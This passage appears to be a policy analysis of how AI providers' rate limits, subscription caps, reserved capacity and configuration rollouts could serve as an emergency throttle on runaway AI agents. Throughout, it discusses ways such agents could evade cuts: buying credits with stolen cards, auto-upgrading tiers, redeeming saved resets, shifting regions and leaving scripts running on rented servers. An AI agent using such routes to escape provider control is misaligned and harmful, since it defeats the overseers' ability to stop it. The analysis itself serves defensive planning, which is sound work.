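Microsoft says it gives each Azure subscription, which is a billing account, a separate quota in tokens per minute for each combination of region, model and deployment type. A deployment is a customer's own named instance of a model. A customer with 240,000 tokens per minute for GPT-4o in the East US region can give it all to one deployment or split it between two. Microsoft sets the limit on requests per minute in proportion to the tokens per minute.

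For OpenAI's models, Foundry keeps a running count of the estimated tokens in a deployment's requests and resets it to zero each minute, instead of using a token bucket. With a limit of *L*, a customer could use *L* in the last second of one minute and *L* again in the first second of the next. Over any period of *t* whole minutes, the customer can use at most (*t* + 1)*L*, the same as with a token bucket that holds one minute's allowance.

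Microsoft tells customers who want more capacity that its limits apply separately to each region and subscription. In its example, a GPT-4.1 quota of 5 million tokens per minute becomes 100 million for a company with two subscriptions and deployments in ten regions. Microsoft enforces no company-wide quota. It adds up a company's monthly use of each model across all subscriptions and regions, but only to determine when responses may become slower. For GPT-5, that threshold is 32 billion tokens. Microsoft could presumably use the same count to enforce a company-wide limit in an emergency.

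Foundry has seven quota tiers, Free and 1 to 6. When a customer's quota starts to limit its use, Foundry automatically moves the customer up a tier, taking account of its payment history and its relationship with Microsoft. In an emergency, these upgrades would work against a cut, because agents that kept doubling their use could earn a higher quota. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades for a subscription with the "NoAutoUpgrade" setting, which Microsoft could probably apply to everyone.

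Foundry already does something very close to emergency throttling. Pay-as-you-go customers share a pool of machines, and when demand approaches the pool's capacity, Foundry temporarily lowers a deployment's effective limit. The customer's official quota stays the same, but requests start to fail with 429 errors and the response headers show the lower limit. The limit usually returns to normal within a few hours. Microsoft built this to prevent overload, but a provider could make emergency cuts the same way, by lowering a temporary limit without changing anyone's quota.

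Microsoft describes this system for OpenAI's models, and it may not cover Claude, which Anthropic operates. Claude also has quotas in Foundry, and they are harder to raise. Mohanty (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that an increase requires an enterprise subscription and that capacity shortages can delay it.

### Google Cloud

Google sells Gemini through the Gemini API, which has the spending limits described in the previous section, and through Google Cloud's Agent Platform. Ordinary pay-as-you-go customers on Agent Platform have no fixed limit. Instead, Google Cloud gives each organization a "prioritized throughput threshold" for each model, based on the organization's spending over the past 30 days.

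| Tier | Spending in 30 days | Larger Gemini models, tokens per minute | Smaller Gemini models, tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 to $250 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 2 | $250 to $2,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 3 | $2,000 to $50,000 | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 4 | over $50,000 | 10,000,000 | 50,000,000 |

As in Bedrock, a burndown rate determines how much each output token counts. Cached input tokens count at a discount, so if the discount is 90 percent, ten count as one.

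Requests up to the threshold get priority, and requests above it go through when Google has spare capacity. When the platform is busy, Google throttles the excess first, though customers below their thresholds can also get 429 errors. The error means that too many customers want the same machines, not that a customer has used up a quota. In June 2026, Google Cloud called the threshold "baseline throughput" and described it as a "predictable performance floor", which was a stronger promise than the current wording.

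Lowering these thresholds might not reduce usage. Suppose a company with a threshold of 10 million tokens a minute uses 8 million, and Google lowers the threshold to 1 million. If enough machines are idle, the company can still use 8 million tokens a minute, but 7 million of them no longer have priority. Cutting other customers' usage would even help the company by freeing more machines.

Google would need to add a hard ceiling or take machines out of the shared pool. Shrinking the pool is crude because it slows any customer who is above the threshold at a busy moment, whether or not they are doing harm. But unlike lower limits on each customer, it restricts a model's total use, however many accounts customers have. The June guide also mentioned a fixed limit of 30,000 requests a minute for each model in each region. The current guide doesn't, but Google evidently can enforce a hard ceiling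 on this platform.

Claude has fixed quotas on Google Cloud. Models launched after May 26, 2026 share a quota with the rest of their family, according to Google Cloud's *Quotas for Anthropic Claude models*. The families are Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable, and each has separate quotas for Google's global endpoint and for each multi-region endpoint, such as those for the United States and the European Union. Lowering the Opus quota would slow all the newer Opus models, so customers couldn't avoid the limit by switching between them. Older models have their own quotas, which would need to be cut separately.

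Google can also block one customer from a whole family of models as a precaution, by setting the customer's quotas to zero. In *Anthropic Claude quotas stuck at 0*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports that every Claude quota on the account was zero because the account had too little usage history. A request to Claude Sonnet 5 returned a 429 error.

### How a company buys capacity in advance

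Customers who share a pool of machines risk having their requests refused when it is busy. A company that can't accept that risk can buy provisioned throughput, which is capacity reserved for one customer. One example is OpenAI's Scale Tier, which covers models released before GPT-5.6 and has published prices.

Suppose a company expects its customer service program on GPT-5.4 to use 400,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens in its busiest minute. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* counts each output token on that model as six, so the program needs 400,000 + 6 × 50,000 = 700,000 tokens a minute. OpenAI sells capacity in units of 50,000 tokens a minute, at $300 a day each. The company needs 14 units, which cost $4,200 a day, and must keep each for at least 30 days, so it pays at least $126,000.

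In return, OpenAI adds the 700,000 tokens to the company's ordinary rate limits and gives its requests priority. OpenAI also guarantees 99.9 percent uptime and a minimum speed for generating text. The company pays whether or not it uses the capacity.

For newer models, OpenAI sells Reserved Tier, measured in dollars per minute. In OpenAI's example, a customer reserves $2 a minute for GPT-5.6. If the customer uses $2.75 worth in a minute, the reservation covers $2 and the customer pays the other $0.75 at the ordinary rate. Excess traffic therefore moves into the shared pool instead of being refused immediately. Customers can use the reservation for standard requests or for the faster, more expensive mode, but not for batch jobs.

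OpenAI's largest customers can commit for longer through Guaranteed Capacity, which launched in May and lets businesses secure computing power for one, two or three years, with bigger discounts for longer terms (Quartz, 2026). Eligible companies can request more than 1 billion tokens a minute, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'*. That is 25 times the highest standard limit for GPT-6 Astra.

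Anthropic no longer sells its similar commitments, called Priority Tier, but existing ones continue, according to its *Service tiers*. A customer chose a model version and a number of input and output tokens per minute for 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. Anthropic aimed for 99.5 percent uptime and treated usage above the commitment as ordinary traffic. Since the longest term was a year, the last commitments should expire by late 2027 unless Anthropic renews them.

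The cloud hosts have their own units, and a company can't easily compare them.

| Host | Unit | How the host describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | provisioned throughput unit (PTU), up to 100,000 in one deployment | dedicated resources with guaranteed capacity |
| Google Cloud | generative AI scale unit (GSU), worth a set number of tokens per second that depends on the model | dedicated and assured capacity at a fixed cost |
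| Amazon Bedrock | model unit, available only at the main endpoint | reserved capacity |

In a 2025 price list, Google Cloud's minimum purchase for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 was 25 units of 350 tokens per second each. That comes to 525,000 tokens a minute, with each output token counting as five.

### Why reserved capacity is so hard to throttle

Providers designed reserved capacity to slow down last. When the shared pool is busy, Google throttles traffic above the thresholds first and directs customers who want assured capacity to provisioned throughput. Microsoft's temporary cuts affect pay-as-you-go deployments, and it recommends provisioned throughput units (PTUs) to customers who can't tolerate those cuts. If a provider reused these systems in an emergency, it would throttle small customers first and might not throttle the largest at all.

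The arithmetic is worst for the biggest buyers. Let *L* be a customer's ordinary limit, *R* its reservation, and *q* the share of the ordinary limit that remains after a cut. If the provider leaves the reservation alone, the customer keeps

(*qL* + *R*) / (*L* + *R*)

of its total allowance. The table shows a 90 percent cut to a customer whose ordinary limit is 40 million tokens a minute.

| Reserved tokens per minute | Share of the total allowance that remains |
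|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 28% |
| 40,000,000 | 55% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 97% |

Customers might also respond to a cut by buying more capacity. According to OpenAI, a company that has signed an order form for Scale Tier can add units through its account page. An emergency plan would have to suspend those purchases.

An emergency cut to reserved capacity could also breach an uptime guarantee if the contract counts deliberate throttling as downtime and the cut outlasts the allowance. In a 30-day month, a 99.9 percent guarantee allows 43 minutes of downtime, and a 99.5 percent guarantee allows 3.6 hours.

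Refunds for suspended capacity would be a minor obstacle for the provider. A unit of GPT-5.5 on Scale Tier costs $750 a day, so OpenAI would refund $187.50 per unit for a six-hour suspension. For a customer with 1,000 units, or 50 million tokens a minute, the refund would be $187,500, which OpenAI can easily afford. The customer's own losses could be much larger, because companies reserve capacity for the products that would be most harmful to interrupt.

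A decent argument for exempting these customers from emergency throttling is that they buy through sales teams and sign contracts, so the provider knows who they are and can call them. Criminals with stolen credit cards are unlikely to buy a three-year commitment, but they could steal an API key from a company that has made that commitment. TechRadar also reports that Guaranteed Capacity is meant for large-scale applications and agents that need uninterrupted computing power. If the emergency involves agents, some of the agents that matter most may be running on capacity that the provider promised not to interrupt.

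The problem is probably smaller for the newest Claude models. Anthropic's remaining Priority Tier commitments don't cover Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Fable 5.1. In the Google-managed version, provisioned throughput works only with regional endpoints, which offer nothing newer than Sonnet 4.6. Claude in Foundry is available only in standard deployments, with no advance commitment. Large customers may have private agreements with Anthropic, but its published offers include much less reserved capacity than OpenAI's.

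Reserved capacity can be subject to ordinary rate limits. In August 2025, Anthropic counted Priority Tier requests toward both the customer's reservation and their regular rate limit, and declined any request that would exceed the regular limit. Customers still got priority when servers were busy, but lowering their regular limit would have slowed their reserved traffic too. A provider that wanted to be able to throttle its largest customers could write the same rule into its next contracts.

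## How do subscription caps work, and how often are they changed?

Providers also sell subscriptions, such as ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro, for a flat monthly fee. API customers pay for each token, but a subscriber pays the same fee for one question a week as for an agent that runs all night, so heavy use by subscribers raises the provider's costs without raising its revenue. The software blogger paddo (2026) argues in *The Raise That Is a Cut* that the usage limit on a flat plan is really its price. The post cites a programmer who pays $800 a month for several Claude subscriptions and estimates that the same tokens would cost about $12,000 through the API.

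This mattered less when subscribers mostly typed questions, because nobody can type around the clock. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can call a model for hours without anyone at the keyboard. *Anthropic unveils new rate limits to curb Claude Code power users* (2025) reported that when Anthropic announced weekly caps in July 2025, it blamed subscribers who were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7". The company also wanted to stop a few people from sharing accounts and reselling access.

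### Anthropic's five-hour and weekly limits

Most paid Claude plans have a five-hour limit and a weekly cap. The five-hour period starts with a subscriber's first message, and the limit resets in full when the period ends. The weekly cap resets at a fixed time that Anthropic assigns to each account. The chatbot, the desktop app and Claude Code all draw on the same allowance. Longer conversations, more capable models and higher effort settings use it up faster. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of the allowance in tokens.

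The Max plan, at $100 a month, gives five times as much use as Pro in each period, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* The Ultra plan above it has no five-hour limit for verified accounts. Max and Ultra have a separate weekly limit for the Fable models. Anthropic could lower that limit without reducing access to its other models.

Like a monthly limit on an API, the weekly cap restricts total use, not speed. Suppose an agent works at a steady pace that would use up its weekly allowance just before the reset. If Anthropic cut the cap by 90 percent and counted past use against it, the agent would stop immediately unless it was in the first tenth of its week. If accounts' reset times are spread evenly over the week, about 90 percent of such agents would stop at once and the rest within 17 hours. But after its next reset, each agent could run at its usual pace for 17 hours before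 stopping for the rest of the week. If the new cap applied only from each account's next reset, the cut would take seven days to reach everyone.

A 90 percent cut to the five-hour limit would work more evenly. An agent that normally takes five hours to use up its allowance could work for half an hour in every five. The five-hour limit is therefore the one to cut first, just as the per-minute limits are on the APIs. On plans with no five-hour limit, the provider would have to introduce one.

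Subscribers who reach a cap may still be able to keep working. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, they can buy usage credits and continue at pay-as-you-go prices. They can also upgrade to a bigger plan, whose limits apply right away, and some have resets that restore their full allowance. Max subscribers also get monthly API credits. If Anthropic lowered the caps but left these options in place, an agent with a stolen credit card could pay to continue.

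### OpenAI's and Google's plans

OpenAI's Codex shares one allowance with ChatGPT Work, which handles tasks such as research and reports. Plus subscribers have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. The Pro plans, at $100, $200 and $500 a month, currently have no five-hour limit. OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages in five hours with GPT-6 Astra, or 350 to 3,000 with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. The ranges are wide because one message can start either a quick edit or a long task.

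The same task uses more of the allowance on some models than on others. For the same model, Fast mode uses the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate, and Ultrafast at 8 times. These rates work like the burndown rates on the cloud platforms, so OpenAI could throttle use of one model without lowering the cap. Doubling the rate for Astra would halve how much Astra a subscriber could use and leave the allowance for other models unchanged. Subscribers would notice only that their allowance was running out faster, so OpenAI would have to explain why.

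Codex users can also save resets for later, and some can buy them. OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* describes a setting that lets users ask Codex to redeem a saved reset once 10 percent or less of an allowance remains. Leaving that setting on during an emergency caused by agents would be a bad idea.

Ordinary chat has looser limits. Free users have been able to send unlimited text messages since the week of August 10, 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT*. In June, Plus users could send 160 messages with GPT-5.5 every three hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller version of the model, according to OpenAI. Switching people to a weaker model is gentler than refusing their requests, and it might be enough if only the strongest model were dangerous.

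In April 2026, subscribers to Google's Gemini app could send up to 100 prompts a day to Gemini 3.1 Pro on the AI Pro plan, or 500 on AI Ultra. On May 17, Google replaced those daily limits with quotas based on computing power, according to Android Sage's *Gemini's new Usage Limits Shows Exactly When When You Hit It* (2026). A prompt now uses more of the quota if it is complex, uses certain features or belongs to a long conversation. Such quotas suit emergency throttling better than prompt limits do, because lowering them mostly affects heavy work and leaves room for short questions.

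### How much notice subscribers get

Providers change these limits often. The table lists seven changes with known dates.

| Change | Announced | Took effect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds weekly caps | July 28, 2025 | August 28, 2025 | 31 days |
| Anthropic doubles Claude Code's five-hour limits | May 6, 2026 | May 6, 2026 | none |
| Anthropic temporarily raises Claude Code's weekly caps by 50% | May 13, 2026 | May 13, 2026 | none |
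| OpenAI suspends the five-hour limit for Codex | July 12, 2026 | July 12, 2026 | none |
| OpenAI restores the five-hour limit for Plus | August 24, 2026 | August 25, 2026 | 1 day |
| Anthropic replaces the 50% increase with a permanent 25% | August 29, 2026 | September 14, 2026 | 16 days |
| OpenAI lowers the allowance on its $200 plan (later canceled) | September 29, 2026 | October 29, 2026, for existing subscribers | 30 days |

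All three increases took effect on the day they were announced, while three of the four reductions came with at least two weeks' notice. The delay was probably a courtesy to customers rather than a technical necessity, since both companies raised the same kinds of limits within a day.

Anthropic's 50 percent increase was supposed to last until July 13, but the company extended it at least four times, to July 19, August 19, August 31 and finally September 13. At least two of these extensions came only a day before the increase was due to end. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gave the August 19 date on July 18. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026) reported that the next extension came on August 18, and that Anthropic warned capacity might be tight in the coming weeks.

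On August 29, Anthropic announced that it was "permanently raising" weekly limits by 25 percent. If the original cap was 100, the temporary one was 150 and the new one is 125 (Saini, 2026, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*), so the new cap is 17 percent below what subscribers had been getting. Anthropic gave both percentages, but Reece (2026), a software developer, had to read the announcement several times to realize that it was bad news.

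If Anthropic had let the increase expire, the caps would have fallen by a third overnight. Temporary increases are common. Anthropic doubled both limits for the last week of December 2025, and OpenAI launched its $100 plan in April 2026 with twice the normal Codex allowance through May 31, according to VibeCodeHQ. A provider running such an offer has a cut already prepared and announced, and can let it take effect on the published date without breaking a promise. The cut would be modest, though, and paddo argues that after four months subscribers thought of 150 as their normal limit.

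Customers can also force a provider to back down. On September 29, OpenAI told subscribers to its $200 plan that their Codex and Work allowance would fall, saying the lower level reflected its "increasingly efficient models". OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* later announced that the reduction was canceled and that people already on the lower allowance would have it doubled to match the rest, which means the planned cut was 50 percent. Anthropic began metering use of Fable 5 in July and reversed the change within two weeks, according to paddo. Customers would presumably have been more patient if either company had been responding to an emergency.

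### Fast cuts when demand is high

OpenAI's restoration of the five-hour limit for Plus is the best-documented fast reduction of 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT, announced it the evening before, as Mendes reported in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. Sottiaux wrote that the limit would smooth the load on OpenAI's computers and keep casual users from accidentally using up a week's allowance in one go. OpenAI had already announced the limit's return once and then postponed it, so the decision was less sudden than the short notice suggests. The weekly allowance stayed the same, so the change only limited how quickly people could use it.

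In an older, quicker case, OpenAI announced temporary rate limits on ChatGPT's new image generator two days after launching it in March 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that heavy use was "melting" the company's GPUs, the chips that run its models. He said that free users would soon get three images a day. OpenAI lacked the capacity to meet demand, so it restricted this one feature for everyone and left the rest of ChatGPT running.

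Google seems to have tightened one limit without announcing it. In March 2026, Google promised subscribers to the Ultra plan for Antigravity, its coding tool, "No weekly rate limit". Then a customer found that their allowance for the Claude models in Antigravity would refresh only after two days. According to *[Ultra] Why is "No weekly rate limit" no longer true?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google then changed the description to "Highest weekly rate limits".

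Some limits routinely fall and rise with demand. Until May 6, 2026, Anthropic reduced Pro and Max subscribers' limits at peak hours. It stopped doing this for Claude Code when it secured the full capacity of a SpaceX data center, 9to5Google reported. OpenAI wrote in June that free users' limits could vary with "system conditions". In April, Google warned that Gemini limits might change without notice and that it might restrict people without a Pro or Ultra plan first. Peak-hour reductions are the closest that subscriptions come to emergency throttling, because the provider lowers the limits of a whole class of customers for a few hours and then restores them.

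Still, the known cuts are small or narrow compared with what an emergency might require. Providers made them to save computing power or money, and none came close to cutting all subscribers' overall use by 90 percent. These cuts show that providers can change the limits of millions of people within a day, but not that they have ever practiced a deep cut. A deep cut would also affect a different group. Peak-hour limits and restrictions on free users slow casual users first, whereas people who run agents around the clock tend to have the expensive plans, which providers are most reluctant to restrict.

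### Resets and faults

OpenAI regularly refills the allowances of whole classes of subscribers at once. VeitB (2026) wrote in *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex (bank rate limit resets)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that until June 2026 the company reset the weekly limits of all Codex users whenever it reached a major milestone or fixed a major bug. Some users disliked these resets because they also restart the week. Someone due a refresh on Friday who gets a reset on Tuesday has to wait until the following Tuesday for the next one, which leaves them worse off if they still had most of their old allowance. On June 12, OpenAI began letting people save resets, and gave one to each Go, Plus, Pro and Business user.

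OpenAI also reset everyone's usage several times between mid-July and late August, including to celebrate another million active users. In September, to make up for the delayed launch of GPT-6 Astra, it gave eligible subscribers a saved reset on the 3rd, another on the 4th and an automatic reset on the 7th. A Pro subscriber who began September 3 with a full allowance could have used four weeks' worth within a week.

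A provider that can set every subscriber's recorded use to zero could presumably also set it to the maximum. Without changing the limits themselves, that would stop everyone who had no credits or saved resets until their next scheduled refresh. But if a provider reset usage to celebrate a milestone during an emergency, it would restore full allowances to agents that a lower cap had stopped.

Subscribers often can't tell whether a limit has changed, they have used more than they thought, or something is broken. In fall 2025, Claude Pro users who expected 40 to 80 hours of use a week reported getting only six to eight, according to *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*. These complaints weren't based on measurements and don't establish that Anthropic had lowered the limits. In June 2026, a fault showed about 3 percent of Pro and Max subscribers the wrong weekly limit. In *Has the 5-hour usage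 session been removed from Codex CLI?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a programmer locked out for six days suspected a hidden fault in the five-hour limit. OpenAI's staff found that the programmer had used up the weekly allowance.

If a provider cut limits in an emergency without a clear notice in the app, it would get the same complaints from far more people. Some users would buy credits or redeem saved resets to fix what they thought was a fault, which would undo part of the cut.

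## How quickly does a changed limit take effect in the servers?

A lower limit could probably reach a provider's servers within seconds or minutes, but no AI provider publishes how long it would need to cut every customer's limit. The delay is the time it takes for staff to change the stored setting, for the control plane to copy it to every region, for the servers that check requests to start using it, and for work they already admitted to finish. Most of the evidence on how fast settings are copied comes from outages, because companies usually publish detailed timelines only when a setting breaks something.

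### From the stored setting to the first refusal

If each account's record holds only the name of its tier, the provider can lower the limits for everyone in that tier at once with a single edit. If each record holds its own copy of the limits, the provider has to edit every record in the tier, which could mean millions of edits.

Google provides the closest thing to an official time. An upgrade from the Free tier to Tier 1 of the Gemini API typically takes effect instantly, and later upgrades do so within ten minutes. Some of those ten minutes may be spent confirming that the customer qualifies, so copying the new limits to the servers may take much less. These times apply only to raising one customer's limits, and Google doesn't say how long it would take to lower the limits for all customers.

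Once a new limit reaches the servers, it may apply from the next request. *Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026) describes the system OpenAI built for Codex and for Sora, its video generator. Each request goes through a single check, which deducts from the user's rate limit and looks for credits if the limit has run out. OpenAI updates credit balances slightly later, to keep an audit trail, and refunds anyone who overshoots their balance. That lag would hardly matter in an emergency. More importantly, limits, free tiers, promotions and credits all feed into one decision, so OpenAI can close them all in one place, at least for these products.

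The guides to limits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, AWS and Microsoft don't explain how long servers keep an old limit in memory, whether a new one goes out in stages, or how many people have to approve it, all of which determine the speed of a fleet-wide cut. A customer could measure part of the delay. Anthropic lets organizations set workspace limits through software, so a company could lower one, send steady traffic from several regions and note when the first 429 errors arrive. However, a change for one customer may spread through the servers differently from a change for everyone.

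### Google's outage of June 12, 2025

Google's quota system can copy a setting around the world in seconds, as it did with a faulty setting in June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

Google checks API requests with Service Control. Each region runs its own copy, which reads quotas and other policies from a database in that region. Google syncs these databases almost instantly because it manages quotas globally.

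On May 29, Google added code to Service Control for extra quota checks. It released the code region by region, but the rollout didn't expose a fault in the code because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during that time. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered the databases. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region, and requests to many Google services failed with 503 errors.

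| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The faulty policy reached every region |
| 2 minutes | Engineers were working on the incident |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| 25 minutes | An emergency switch was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and smaller regions were recovering first |
| 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice |

Recovery in Google's large Iowa region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. As copies of Service Control restarted, they all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, so Google had to slow the restarts. Some products took longer to recover. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a log of Google's status updates, gives the incident's total length as 7 hours and 27 minutes.

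The emergency switch is the most useful part of this timeline for anyone planning a throttle. Google had shipped the new code with a "red button" to turn it off, but engineers who knew the cause still needed about 15 minutes to get the button ready and about another 15 to roll it out. The servers were crashing, and healthy ones might have accepted the change sooner.

BTW Media reported that existing streaming and infrastructure services largely kept running while the APIs for managing them failed. If this happened during an emergency involving agents, an agent's program on a rented server could keep running while its owner couldn't use Google's tools to stop it.

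After the outage, Google froze changes to Service Control, including manual policy pushes. It promised to copy global data such as quota settings gradually, leaving time to catch faults, even where the business wants a setting everywhere at once. Google's quota changes may therefore no longer spread "within seconds". Google also promised that Service Control would fail open, letting requests through when one of its checks broke. This is sensible for reliability, but if the quota check broke during an emergency cut, Service Control would stop enforcing the lower limit.

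Configuration changes have also disrupted Google's AI models directly. On February 27, 2026, customers of the Gemini API on Google Cloud got more errors than usual for 2 hours and 9 minutes. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026) lists a configuration change as the preliminary cause, and Google restored service by reversing it.

### Cloudflare's two outages

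Cloudflare, which handles Anthropic's web traffic, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a file that helps its software tell bots from people. A change to database permissions added duplicate rows to the file, pushing it past the software's limit of 200 entries. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, where the software crashed when loading it.

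At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack. Customers saw the first errors at 11:28 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services were back at 17:06.

On December 5, another setting spread through Cloudflare's network between 08:47 and 08:48 UTC and caused errors for customers who accounted for 28 percent of its web traffic. Engineers sent out a correction at 09:11, and it had reached the whole network by 09:12. The setting was a kill switch engineers were using to turn off an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. An emergency throttle that a provider has never tried could fail in the same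 way.

Cloudflare designed these settings to take effect quickly. *Code Orange* (2025) describes a system that delivers a new setting to 90 percent of servers within seconds, but acknowledges that such speed is "rarely necessary". By May 2026, Cloudflare had moved most of its internal changes to a gradual process with constant monitoring and automatic reversal. It also rehearsed emergency access with more than 200 staff, because its own security systems had kept engineers from the tools they needed during the outages.

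### Fast changes and staged changes

A change released in stages can still cause an outage. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft network that carries traffic to websites and apps, was already releasing settings in stages in October 2025. On October 29, a faulty setting passed every health check because it caused a crash only later, during a cleanup step, after it had reached the whole network. According to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) in *Azure Front Door*, settings used to spread in 5 to 10 minutes, and after the outage Microsoft lengthened this to about 45 minutes.

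By March 2026 the time had fallen to about 20 minutes, and Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Azure Front Door* that they expected it to reach 15 minutes by the end of April. Microsoft could speed up updates again because each server now tries a new setting in an isolated process that carries no traffic. When engineers injected a faulty setting in a January drill, that process crashed as intended and the system halted the update within about five seconds. Microsoft doesn't say whether it distributes Foundry's quotas through a similar system.

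Waiting 20 minutes for safety is reasonable for most settings, but it could be too long for an emergency cut. If the cut reaches one region at a time, customers can move their work to regions it hasn't reached yet.

Automatic reversal could also undo a cut. Cloudflare's system monitors each release and reverses it if signs of failure appear. A deep cut is meant to cause many refused requests, which monitoring software could easily misclassify as a fault. Servers that fall back on the last setting known to work would then return to normal limits. A provider would need to configure its monitoring system in advance to recognize a deliberate cut.

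Much of this conflict goes away if the provider prepares the cut beforehand. It could send a table of emergency limits to every region, slowly and with all the usual checks, and leave it inactive. In an emergency, staff would change one value that selects which table the servers use. Staff could send out that change quickly because the value would have only a few permitted settings, and the provider could have tested each one on its own staff's accounts. Google's red button suggests that the preparation should also cover whatever takes up the 15 minutes before a rollout.

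### What a customer can use before the cut takes hold

A cut can reach the servers and still have no effect for a while, because a full token bucket lasts until the customer empties it. After a cut from 2 million tokens a minute to 200,000 that leaves a stored 2 million alone, a customer who uses *u* tokens a minute, where *u* is more than 200,000, empties the bucket in

2,000,000 / (*u* − 200,000) minutes.

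At the old maximum rate, this takes 67 seconds. At 1 million tokens a minute, it takes 2.5 minutes, and at 400,000 it takes 10 minutes.

The stored tokens survive if the provider's software changes only the refill rate. If it also lowers the bucket's capacity and caps the balance at that capacity whenever it handles a request, the excess is discarded at the next request. Anthropic doesn't specify which applies to its API, but the difference is small if its buckets hold only a second's worth of tokens.

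Slow copying is more costly. If the new limit takes *d* minutes to arrive and the bucket starts full, the most that the customer can use in the first hour after the decision is

2,000,000 + 2,000,000*d* + 200,000(60 − *d*) tokens.

The table applies this formula to delays from the cases above. The last column shows how much a group of agents' use would grow during each delay if it doubled every ten minutes and no limit applied.

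| Delay | Where such a delay occurred | Most tokens in the first hour | Growth of the agents before the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nowhere | 14 million | none |
| 1 minute | Cloudflare's settings, December 2025 | 15.8 million | 1.07-fold |
| 10 minutes | upper bound for Gemini tier upgrades | 32 million | 2-fold |
| 20 minutes | Azure Front Door, March 2026 | 50 million | 4-fold |
| 40 minutes | Google's red button, including diagnosis | 86 million | 16-fold |
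| 45 minutes | Azure Front Door after its October outage | 95 million | 23-fold |

Without a cut, the customer could use 122 million tokens in that hour. A cut that takes effect after 45 minutes still prevents some of that use, but reducing the copying time from 20 minutes to one prevents far more than emptying every bucket would.

Other kinds of limit have no stored balance, and lowering them may restrict customers more at first. On Foundry, the token count for OpenAI's models resets each minute. If the limit fell to 200,000 tokens after a customer had already used 1.2 million in that minute, the customer would get no more until the next reset.

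Lowering Google's ten-minute spending limit would have a longer effect. Suppose a Tier 1 customer has been spending a steady $1 a minute, the most allowed, and Google lowers the limit from $10 to $1. The customer has already spent $10 in the last ten minutes, so Google would refuse every request for about nine minutes, until enough of that spending was more than ten minutes old. This would disrupt a hospital's software more than a gradual slowdown would.

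### Answers, agents and batches already under way

Most rate limits apply when a request arrives, so lowering them doesn't stop a model in the middle of an answer. Similarly, when Azure Front Door's settings change, requests already under way finish on the old ones. The remaining answers usually last seconds, but GPT-6 Astra can produce 128,000 tokens in a single answer, which would take about 21 minutes at an assumed 100 tokens a second.

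Amazon Bedrock's second endpoint is an exception, because it ends an answer early when the customer's output quota runs out. Suppose a customer has 100 answers in progress, each growing by 100 tokens a second, and AWS lowers the output quota to 60,000 tokens a minute. If the servers apply the new quota immediately, the answers will use it up in six seconds and all stop unfinished. The customer's software may then resend all 100 requests, starting each answer over. OpenAI's guide advises against automatically repeating a request when an error interrupts an answer that the program has already started to use.

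On this endpoint, cutting a quota could also block a program completely. When a program sets no maximum answer length, AWS reserves the model's own maximum against the input quota. If that maximum is 128,000 tokens and AWS has cut the quota to 100,000, the endpoint will reject every request from that program, however short.

Agents are easier to interrupt than long answers because they send a new request at every step. Unless a step is very long, a lowered limit would pause an agent within seconds or minutes. However, the program that runs the agent keeps its history and can continue as soon as a request gets through. Anything the agent has already started elsewhere, such as a script on a rented server, keeps running because it needs no more tokens.

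Lowering Anthropic's limit on creating hosted agents and sessions would not affect existing sessions. To slow those, Anthropic would have to limit model use within each session or pause the sessions.

Batches could take the longest to finish after a limit is cut. Anthropic keeps each batch request in its queue until the model has processed it, and an OpenAI background request with an eight-hour window, submitted just before the cut, could still be running hours later. None of the guides to limits describes what happens to work already in the queue.

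The provider could cancel the queued jobs instead. When customers cancel a batch themselves, it can take up to 10 minutes to be fully canceled, and any partial results are kept, according to OpenAI's reference page *Cancel batch*. However, a user reported a wait of about 30 minutes in *Api-Batch blocked in status*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Pausing the queue would save customers from having to submit everything again, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents a way to do this.

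### Retries after a mass refusal

A deep cut makes customers send more requests, at least for a while, because most of their software retries automatically. Suppose customers send 100,000 requests a minute, a cut lets only 10,000 through, and each request gets up to three attempts, the default in Anthropic's libraries. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of refusal, a request fails for good with probability *p*³. Nine tenths of requests must fail, so

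*p*³ = 0.9, and *p* ≈ 0.97.

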